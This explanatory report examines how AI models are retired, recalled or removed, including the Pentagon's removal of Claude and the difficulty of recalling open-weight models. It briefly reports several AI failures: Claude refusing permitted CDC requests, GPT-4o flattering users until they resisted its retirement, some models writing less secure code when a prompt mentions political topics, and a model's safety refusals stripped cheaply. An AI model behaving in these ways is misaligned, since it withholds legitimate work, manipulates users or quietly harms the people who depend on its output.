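Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term, and hopes to make past models publicly available again someday. It acknowledges that retirement forces users to switch models and cuts researchers off from models they are studying. It also mentions risks to safety and to the welfare of the models, which may have interests that people should consider.

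Storing a model is cheap compared with running it. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, stored with one byte per weight, takes up about 671 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The chips needed to run it cost many times as much as the drive.

The commitment changes very little for customers at present. Their requests start to fail on the retirement date, just as they would if Anthropic had deleted the model. The main benefit is that the decision is reversible. If researchers discover in 2028 that a certain kind of training causes a hidden fault, Anthropic could load an old model and check it for the fault. If a hospital disputes what a retired model would have told a patient, someone could run the model again, provided Anthropic had also kept the system prompt, the classifiers and software that can still run the weights.

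Keeping a copy of a withdrawn model has some risks. Microsoft still had a copy of Tay and accidentally put it back online. A company that promises to preserve every model may also have to break that promise if a regulator orders it to delete one, as the FTC ordered Everalbum to do.

OpenAI makes no comparable promise in its retirement policy. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a developer who accepted that GPT-4o had to be retired asked the company whether it would delete the weights or keep them, if only in storage that outsiders couldn't access. The developer also asked whether OpenAI had an internal process for documenting the model's behavior, including known edge cases.

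### Two ways to understand the protest

The protest is partly an argument for keeping old models available, because people had arranged their work around GPT-4o and a newer model with higher benchmark scores does not automatically replace it. At the time of the first removal, OpenAI was also about to make ChatGPT more careful with personal questions, such as whether to leave a partner. Willison relayed the concern that people who already relied on it for such advice could suddenly lose that help. Lai recommends planned endings for models that people treat as companions, with archives, optional access to the old model, or some way to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one.

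Others saw the protest as a sign that GPT-4o should go sooner. VentureBeat reported the argument that the campaign was itself evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its removal. According to Wu, an OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" in November 2025 and hoped it would die soon. That was a needlessly cruel way to put it to people who were grieving, but the worry behind it is serious. GPT-4o still flattered users after the April 2025 rollback, and people tend to rate flattering answers highly. If a company restores a model whenever enough users love it, it may keep a harmful one in service because users love the behaviour that makes it harmful.

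Taken alone, this argument would turn every objection into proof that the model was bad, but people also get attached to old text editors and discontinued cars. Separate evidence, such as the replies to the 17-year-old in Keeman and Keeman's test, gives the argument some force for GPT-4o. That evidence supports keeping GPT-4o away from people in distress. It does not apply to someone who used the model to name products, and it does not justify giving anyone only 15 days' notice.

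OpenAI could have reduced the conflict without keeping GPT-4o any longer. It restored the model in August 2025 and retired it in February 2026. If it had announced the retirement date in August, subscribers would have had six months' notice, as much as OpenAI now promises its business customers.

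## The removal of Claude from the Pentagon

Between late February and early October 2026, the US Department of Defense removed Anthropic's Claude from its systems because of a dispute over contract terms. Those systems included the classified networks where Claude had been the only large language model. Claude had not malfunctioned, so the case doesn't show how to repair a faulty model, but it is the best-documented removal of a frontier model from products that other people had built around it.

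The Pentagon, as the customer, set its own date for removing Claude, whereas OpenAI's customers had to adapt to the date OpenAI chose for retiring GPT-4o. The Pentagon still needed about seven months to remove Claude, and it postponed its deadline during that time.

### Two uses that Anthropic would not permit

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security work. That July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. These undisputed facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

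In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human intervention. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch from Claude to another supplier if it wanted to.

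On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then announced that Anthropic was a "supply-chain risk to national security", and the Pentagon made the designation formal on March 3. The government normally reserves this label for foreign adversaries (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

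On August 27, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the designation was arbitrary. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case, finding it reasonable to worry that Anthropic's restrictions could make a military operation fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

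The litigation was still going on in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The removal did not depend on the outcome, because even the San Francisco judge accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

### Who could have switched Claude off

In January 2026, after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Palantir, a defence software company, hosted Claude on classified networks. Anthropic has called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a sign that it might lose access to Claude. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asking what would happen if the software went down or "some refusal happened" during the next such operation.

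Anthropic could not have switched Claude off remotely, because it had no access to the models once they were running in a national security system. It also could not see how the military used them. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The two bans existed only in the contract. The government at first justified the designation partly by saying that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models, but retreated from that claim in court.

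A refusal is harder to rule out, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix that. Michael's worry was therefore reasonable, but it applies to any language model. Testing the model on realistic military requests before an operation would protect better than changing supplier, since the next supplier's model may refuse different things.

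On the classified systems, the customer and its contractors controlled whether the model stayed in use. Anthropic could shut down Claude Fable 5 worldwide in June because every request to that model went through the company or its cloud partners. With Claude Gov, Anthropic could presumably have done little more than refuse to supply the next version.

### Why there was only one model to remove

Claude reached the classified networks in late 2024 through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon's cloud division. Any rival had to pass the same security checks before it could follow. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a top-secret facility clearance, which a company needs to support classified projects. A process that slow gives the first company to complete it a long period without competition, during which people doing classified work build their tools on the only model they are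 allowed to use.

Another reason, Michael said, was that Anthropic's rivals had not tried as hard to win large organisations as customers, for example by sending engineers to work alongside them. Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" at the Pentagon.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. There were many other AI companies, but two weeks later Anthropic was still the only one with models on the classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The US was by then at war with Iran, and the military was using Claude mainly to search and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports.

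Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon's positions contradicted each other. The Pentagon called Claude an unacceptable risk and barred contractors from using it on military work, but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without its restrictions, on the grounds that the company was essential to national security. These positions are hard to reconcile as judgments about risk. They make more sense if the Pentagon wanted to stop using Claude but did not yet have a replacement.

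### A deadline that moved

Six months from Trump's order would have been August 27. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2. Davies then issued a nearly identical memo, dated April 2, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense, which obtained both memos, reported in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) that the main difference was that the second no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

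The first memo told officials to prioritise removing Claude from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. It also allowed exemptions, but only for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative", according to *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026). The systems the Pentagon most wanted to clear first therefore also had the best case for keeping Claude longer.

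Passing the order down took much of the time. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on May 21, seven weeks after the second memo. On July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors, asking them to find and report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1. Some contractors had heard earlier, but one that first learned of the deadline from that letter had 54 of the original 180 days left. It would have had 82 if the laboratory had not kept four weeks for its own paperwork.

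Small companies moved much faster. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites an investor who said that within days, ten defence start-ups had backed off using Claude for military work and begun replacing it. Many depended on defence contracts, so they had a strong reason to hurry. They could also start using other commercial models immediately, because they didn't need approval to run a new model on a classified network.

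### What had to change besides the model

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* said that swapping models on a classified network would take minutes, and predicted that retraining people would take much longer. A source close to Palantir told the magazine that swapping was "simple". That fairly describes the last step, in which engineers send requests to a new model instead of the old one. It leaves out most of what people had built on the old model, and the work of getting the new one onto the network.

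Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks, but the models still had to be installed. In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

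The largest known task in removing Claude was replacing it in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Early in the phase-out, Reuters reported in Air Force Times that Maven used many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software.

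Ordinary programs written with Claude Code, such as one that sorts reports by date, will keep working without Claude. Steps that call a model each time they run are harder to replace. Suppose a workflow picks out every place and date in a set of reports and passes them to a program that draws a map. If the new model writes "3 March" where Claude wrote "2026-03-03", the map program may reject the entry. An engineer can fix that in an afternoon. It takes much longer to find out whether the new model misses more places than Claude did, because somebody has to test it on reports for which people have already worked out the right answers.

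Developers told Reuters that they would lose agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Each agent is smaller than Maven's workflows but may be harder to replace, because it may have no documentation and be understood only by the analyst who built it. Palantir knows its own product and has engineers who can rebuild it.

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described the military's Claude as more like a chatbot than an agent acting freely, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Her description is compatible with the developers' account, since their agents searched data. This limited role also made replacing Claude less dangerous, because if the new model summarised a report badly, a person could still notice before anyone acted on it.

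A replacement has to pass a security review before it can be used on a classified system. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said recertifying systems that ran on Anthropic's products could take months. Kahn said getting even Microsoft Office installed at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months".

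Commercial customers have no such step, or a much lighter one. The furniture shop could test a new model on Monday and use it on Tuesday, but a Pentagon team that had finished rewriting its prompts might still have had to wait for permission to run them.

People who had used Claude for months had learned which prompts it handled badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, worried that this bias would get slightly worse early in the transition because staff would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

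Replacing Claude with a more accurate model can still increase the number of errors in finished reports. In a hypothetical example, Claude makes 100 errors in 10,000 summaries, but 80 are in the spelling of foreign names, which analysts have learned to check, so only 20 get through. A replacement makes 60 errors, but only 15 are in names, so 45 get through. The problem should shrink as analysts get to know the new model. Until then, a test that counted only the model's own errors would show an improvement even though the finished reports had become less accurate.

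### Finding every use

Contractors had to find where they were using Claude before they could remove it. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a customer may not know that a tool relies on Anthropic. For example, an engineering firm might rent a document-search program that never mentions Anthropic, even though the program's maker gets its summaries from a second company that uses Claude to write them.

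The Pentagon also narrowed the ban. Hegseth's original announcement, quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Pentagon later limited this to work on defence contracts. The narrower rule was much fairer to companies with civilian customers, but in one way harder to follow. Instead of simply cancelling its subscription, a firm that wanted to keep using Claude for civilian customers had to keep that use separate from its defence work and be able to show that it had.

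Contractors also had to certify that they had complied. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that most vendors would find it really hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. Their software might, for example, contain open-source code from Anthropic. If that code was a harmless formatting tool that never contacted a model, removing it would do little for security, but the ban covered all of the company's products and services.

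The FTC had also relied on a sworn statement when it ordered Everalbum to delete its models, but Everalbum was one company accounting for models it had made itself. The Pentagon needed statements from many companies about software that others had written, so some of those statements were probably wrong even though the signers were honest.

### Seven months, and a disagreement about Maven

On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the Pentagon said its use of Claude had ended. A few days later Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the same on CBS and added that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone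 n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

The removal took a little over seven months from Trump's order, far longer than minutes but well short of Saunders's 12 to 18 months. People may well have taken longer to adapt than the software, as forecast, but nobody has published a measurement of how well analysts work with the new models.

Saunders may have been wrong about the certification partly because the estimate was for a whole system. Palantir's software was already on the classified networks and stayed there, so reviewers may have needed to examine only the new model and the parts that Palantir rebuilt. The Pentagon's leaders also wanted the change badly, and a review that normally takes a year can go faster when the defense secretary is waiting for it. If the reviewers saved time by checking less, any problems they missed may not appear for a while.

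The end date is less certain for Maven than for the rest. Michael said on September 10 that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but people who spoke to the BBC said Claude was still in Maven in late September. If the Pentagon was still testing replacements in early June, the move can't have happened much earlier.

Both accounts could be accurate if they describe different things. Palantir might have moved the workflows the military used every day and left Claude installed for a few others, or as a backup in case the new models failed. Keeping the old version ready is good practice in a software release. Michael may also have overstated the progress, as officials often do near a deadline. The disagreement matters because Maven was the system that people outside the Pentagon knew most about, and they still could not agree on whether Claude had been removed from it.

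### What the change cost

No one has published the total cost of the removal. The best evidence on what users lost comes from people who spoke anonymously to Reuters, mostly before or just after they gave up Claude. One official said that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", but called the change wasteful. Some staff had gone back to searching large data sets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. A senior official said developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, but added that they should not have relied on a single tool.

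A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to create new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

The bet was defensible. Suppose rebuilding an agency's tools takes 100 days of staff time, and there is a 40% chance that a settlement will make it unnecessary. Waiting then saves 40 days of work on average. But if no settlement comes, the agency has to do the same work in less time, and it usually cuts testing. Any new workflows it builds on Claude while waiting add to the work.

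The lawsuits made it harder for contractors to decide how to replace Claude. If Anthropic won, a judge could have required agencies and contractors to reverse some of the changes they had just made. Contractors therefore had to choose between committing fully to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. The second option can cost little if a company just keeps its old prompts and a record of the settings, but it becomes expensive if engineers maintain two working versions of everything.

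In September, Michael said the change had "been great". He said people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Anthropic's models, and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had good reason to present the result as a success. The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude. AI models improved considerably between February and September, so if Maven's Claude had not been updated since the dispute, users were comparing an old model with new ones.

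Still, Michael could be right. The people who told Reuters that Claude was the best were also giving opinions, and they were annoyed at losing it. One contractor complained at the time that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Grok could still be faster, and for some tasks an analyst would gladly accept less consistency in exchange for speed.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could do the work of four hours on government systems. The official blamed the GenAI.mil portal, which did not let users build agents, connect the models to other software or use them inside an email inbox, so the difference does not measure the loss from giving up Claude. Claude had never been added to the portal, and adding it with the same limits would not have solved the problem.

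### What several suppliers solve

Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. In March he had said he wanted all the leading companies on the same terms because "I need redundancy". *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil by the end of August.

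He is right about the mistake. Most of the seven months went on work that a second approved supplier would have shortened or made unnecessary, such as installing and certifying new models on the classified networks. With a second model already running there, the Pentagon could have moved its simplest work within days of the dispute. It would also have been better placed to negotiate, and under less pressure to treat a disagreement about contract terms as an emergency.

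A simple calculation shows how much protection extra suppliers give. Let $p$ be the chance of losing any one supplier in a given year for reasons of its own, such as a dispute or a bankruptcy. Let $c$ be the chance of something that takes away all of them at once, such as a failure of the platform they all run on. With $n$ suppliers, the chance of being left with none is

$P = c + (1-c)\,p^n$

Suppose that $p$ is 5% and $c$ is 1%. With one supplier, the chance is about 6%. A second supplier cuts it to about 1.2%, and a third only to about 1.0%. Most of the benefit comes from the second supplier, and adding more can't bring the chance below $c$. If the Pentagon reaches several companies' models through Palantir's software, for example, it still depends on Palantir.

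The companies' reasons for leaving may also be less independent than the formula assumes. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its staff. One of OpenAI's senior robotics engineers resigned over the same issues. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If the Pentagon insists on the same terms for every company, a use of AI that one company finds intolerable may be intolerable to the others.

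The other limitation is that an available supplier may not be ready to take over. A prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another, so each workflow has to be tested on every model that might run it. Suppose the Pentagon has 200 important workflows and each supplier releases four new versions a year. Testing would take 800 rounds a year with one supplier and 2,400 with three, and three suppliers would also mean three sets of security reviews and three sets of quirks for staff to learn. Testing each workflow on a main model and one backup would take 1,600 rounds and, by the calculation above, provide most of the protection.

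The Pentagon will be tempted to skip even that. Michael said that each model has different strengths depending on the mission, which is a good reason to give each task to the model that does it best. But if a targeting workflow runs only on Grok because Grok is fastest, the Pentagon depends on xAI for that workflow as completely as it once depended on Anthropic. Having ChatGPT elsewhere on the network helps only if someone has already made the workflow run on it.

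Hilton's advice to Google's engineers to practise a rollback while nothing is wrong would suit this problem well. Once a month, the Pentagon could run one Maven workflow on its backup model for a day and compare its results with the main model's. Analysts would learn the backup model's mistakes while they still had the main model to check against.

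## Open-weight models that their makers cannot recall

Anthropic could not have switched off the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, because it had no access to them there. A company that publishes a model's weights likewise cannot switch off the copies that other people download. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, but did not upload the weights until July 27, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. For those 11 days, Moonshot could presumably have withdrawn K3 from everyone by refusing their requests, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. After the upload, it could withdraw only the copies it ran itself.

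Chinese companies publish most of the popular open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones by March 2026. Many of the businesses using the Chinese models are American, which has worried some members of Congress.

### Every download is a complete copy

An open-weight model is a set of files, usually on the Hugging Face website. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without contacting the maker. If Moonshot found a serious fault in its K3 model, it could delete the files from its own page, but this would not affect copies that people already had. It might not stop new downloads either, because users often convert popular models to other formats and upload the results.

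Moonshot could also publish a corrected version, but each user would have to hear about it, decide it was worth having, download it, test it with their own prompts and switch to it. The download for an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, would be about a terabyte at one byte per weight.

CrowdStrike could send the corrected file to every machine that was still online, so only the crashed ones needed repairing one by one. With open weights, the owner of every copy has to act. The owner of a crashed computer also knows that something is wrong, but the owner of a model with a hidden fault may not, because the model keeps answering.

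### The House chairmen's warning

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report focuses on three companies.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes one that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company favoured Qwen over ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China (2025).

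DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and running expenses. The third company, Anysphere, makes the programming tool Cursor and built its main model on a Moonshot model.

Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had not paid them. Alibaba therefore had no Airbnb account to close, and if it found a fault in its Qwen models, it might not know which businesses to warn.

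*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports a warning from House committee chairmen that removing Chinese open-weight models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen base this on Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose cheap network equipment spread among small American phone carriers until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) write in the foreword to their report that removing foreign technology of this kind "takes years". For AI models, they write only that replacing adapted copies "can take months of work".

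DoorDash's estimates also suggest that replacing a Chinese model takes months at most. The company estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one embedded in a larger system, and said it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. DoorDash had an interest in making its dependence look small, but its estimate is close to the seven months the Pentagon took to remove Claude from a much more tightly regulated network. A company can usually load a different model onto the same chips, whereas replacing a Huawei radio may mean sending someone up a tower.

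Withdrawing a model across the whole economy could still take years, because somebody has to find the copies first. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. The chairmen reasonably argue that this makes a model much harder to trace than a piece of equipment. Delays can also add up along a chain of suppliers. If four companies each need four months, and each can start only when its supplier has finished, the last one finishes after 16 months.

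The chairmen make 12 recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) lists several:

- Keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.
- Evaluate Chinese models systematically.
- Create a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models behind a product.
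- Build American open-weight models that can compete.

The bill of materials would help most with correcting a fault, because a business could look up whether it used a model named in a warning. It would be just as useful for faults in American models. American open-weight models would address the chairmen's concern about China, but their makers couldn't recall them either.

### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer

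Anysphere's model, Composer, is a well-documented example of how a published model ends up inside another company's product:

1. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 and published its weights.
2. Fireworks AI, a hosting company, ran K2.5 for Anysphere under what Moonshot called "an authorized commercial partnership", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.
3. Anysphere trained K2.5 further, first on a large collection made up mostly of code and then by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The result was Composer 2, released in March 2026.
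4. Customers use Composer in Cursor, and put the code it writes into their own programs.

Anysphere chose K2.5 after testing several things, including how well candidate models predicted its own code, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

Suppose Moonshot discovered that K2.5 often writes an insecure password check, and published a corrected version. Anyone using K2.5 directly could install it, but for Cursor's customers the correction would stop at step 3. Composer's weights started as the old K2.5's weights, so they may still contain the fault, and replacing them with the corrected K2.5 would discard all of Anysphere's own training.

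Anysphere could try to keep both sets of changes:

$w_C' = w_K' + (w_C - w_K)$

Here $w_K$ is the old K2.5, $w_K'$ is the corrected one and $w_C$ is Composer. The part in brackets is everything Anysphere's training changed, and the formula adds it to the corrected model. This takes very little computing and sometimes works when the changes are small. But the changes were fitted to the old weights, so they may not work with the new ones.

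Anysphere had also changed the model a lot. One of its executives said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's share at 85%. Repeating that training on a corrected K2.5 would take about 5.7 times as much computing as the base model did (0.85 / 0.15).

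Anysphere could more realistically repair Composer directly, with new examples or rewards. It could deliver the repair quickly, because Composer is available only through Cursor, and the company says its training on real use can produce an improved version several times a day. Cursor's users would therefore have to wait for Anysphere to act, but would not have to install anything. They would still need to find the insecure password checks already in their own programs.

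A customer might not have known that a warning about Kimi mattered. Anysphere did not name the base model when it launched Composer 2, and the connection became public only after an independent developer identified it, according to the House report. Anysphere then named K2.5 as the base model, including in its technical report. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and by the end of November Cursor had become Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). A customer would now have to know that Composer, a model in Grok Build, began as Kimi.

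### Faults that survive further training

Further training doesn't automatically remove a fault in the original model. Training changes a model's behaviour where the examples or rewards favour different behaviour, so a fault that none of them address may well remain.

The Jamestown Foundation describes a likely case from Uganda, where developers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-3 to make a chatbot in a local language. The China Media Project found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China. If the developers' training examples were mostly about using the local language well, they would not have corrected what Qwen-3 had learned about Chinese politics.

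The chatbot also softened criticism of Uganda's government, which is harder to explain because Chinese censorship rules are unlikely to have required it. Qwen-3 may have learned a general habit of deferring to governments, much as the goblin habit in OpenAI's models spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The developers' own examples could also be the cause. Asking the original Qwen-3 the same questions would help distinguish between these explanations.

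A fault in a programming model could be harder to notice. Bot Mutiny reports that the chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This does not show that K2.5 or Composer has the fault. If K2.5 did have it, Anysphere's training might not have removed it, since few programming tasks mention Xinjiang or Taiwan. Ordinary programming tests would be unlikely to reveal the fault, but a tester could check for it by giving Composer the same task with and without a mention of a sensitive topic and comparing the code.

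### How long old versions stay in use

Composer also shows how long a company may keep using an old base model. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Anysphere released Composer 2.5 on May 18, 2026, using the same K2.5 base as Composer 2. Anysphere was still selling Composer 2.5 after the change of name to Grok Build, four months after Moonshot published the weights of K3. This was reasonable, because Anysphere would have had to repeat much of its own training to move to a newer base.

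Other developers also seem slow to replace models. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects that use published models. It found a change of model in 406 of 2,814 comparisons between consecutive releases, or about 14%. Changes to software libraries, the ready-made code that programs rely on, were three times as frequent.

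When developers changed models, they usually added a new one and kept the old one, sometimes to test the old model with the new. The study covers many kinds of published model, not just chatbots, and a model that remains in a project's code may no longer be in regular use. Still, a maker that publishes a corrected version should not expect most projects to adopt it in their next release.

Meta released few new Llama models in the year before Lambert and Brand's report, but people kept downloading the mostly older family. Total Llama downloads rose by about 152 million in six months, from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026. Llama was also still the starting point for about 10% of the new adapted models on Hugging Face.

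Llama's use through OpenRouter, a gateway service like Vercel's, fell much faster. Its share of the text that open models processed there dropped from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, though these figures cover only the ten most popular models each month, so some use may have continued. The faster fall makes sense because a developer who rents a model can often switch by changing a name in the program, while one who has adapted a copy has more to lose by switching.

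None of these figures shows how many people use a model. Automated programs download the same files repeatedly, which inflates the totals, while a company can download a model once and run it on thousands of machines for years. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, points out that no central source of data shows how far open models have spread. A maker therefore can't tell when the last copy of a faulty version is gone.

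*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half of its peak. This works for comparing how quickly scientists move on from models, but it is the wrong measure for a recall. If a faulty model peaked at 10,000 users, its lifespan would end when fewer than 5,000 remained, and all of them could still be running it with the fault.

### A model that nobody can take away

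Open weights are hard to recall, which is also one of the best reasons to use them. When Anthropic cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 on June 12, a company running Qwen on its own servers would not have lost access to its model.

DoorDash's code reviewer sends simpler work to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery. One of DoorDash's founders described the arrangement on July 6, five days after Anthropic restored Fable. If Fable became unavailable again, DoorDash could keep using Kimi for the simpler work and send the harder work to another model.

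Open weights would also have solved several problems for customers of hosted models. The Canadian wellness company could have run a model on Canadian servers without waiting for Google to offer one there. The furniture shop would not have received a more generous model one Monday without asking for it. If its own copy started promising refunds, the shop could retrain that copy, test it on old conversations and put it into service on its own schedule. It would need a competent engineer to do this, but not necessarily one who worked for the model's maker.

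A downloaded copy also gives some protection against China. The chairmen warn that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Neither would stop a company from running a copy it already had under an earlier licence. The company would depend on Moonshot or Alibaba only for the next version, and could choose another maker's model instead. Because an old model soon falls behind, the company would still be dependent, but much less than a carrier is on Huawei.

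In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted by Quartz (2026), the chairmen acknowledged some of these advantages: lower costs, greater customisation and "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers". They also conceded that American developers had not yet matched the combination of price, performance and flexibility that draws businesses to Chinese models.

None of the three companies immediately answered The Record's request for comment on the November report. DoorDash had replied to the July letter that it supported American leadership in AI and wanted the technology to benefit the wider American economy, not only the largest companies, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026). In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese industry experts called the inquiry political and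 warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is run by the Chinese state and has an obvious interest in the matter, but the point about costs is probably correct.

A government can still order companies in its own country to stop using an open model, and the chairmen's proposed restrictions would do this for federal contractors. But it has to reach each user, whereas with Fable the US government needed to write to only one company.

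The same independence protects people who misuse a model. In September 2026, an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the House report, the refusal rate of Zhipu's model fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after changes costing an estimated $4,400. The provider of a hosted model can respond to such a discovery by adding a new classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable. Zhipu could add one to its own service, but an attacker with a copy of the model would run it without the classifier.

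The case for open weights is therefore very strong for a model that answers questions from Airbnb guests, but much weaker for one that can break into their bank accounts. A maker's last real chance to keep a dangerous ability from strangers is before it publishes the weights.

### The "full shutdown" in SB 1047

California's legislature had to deal with this problem when it passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. It defined this as stopping the model's training and shutting down the model and all its adapted versions wherever the developer controlled them.

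State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had clarified that the shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, after open-source developers objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. Under the final wording, Meta could have published a very large Llama model and met the requirement by being able to stop its own copies. A rule covering every copy would in effect have banned companies from publishing the weights of such models.

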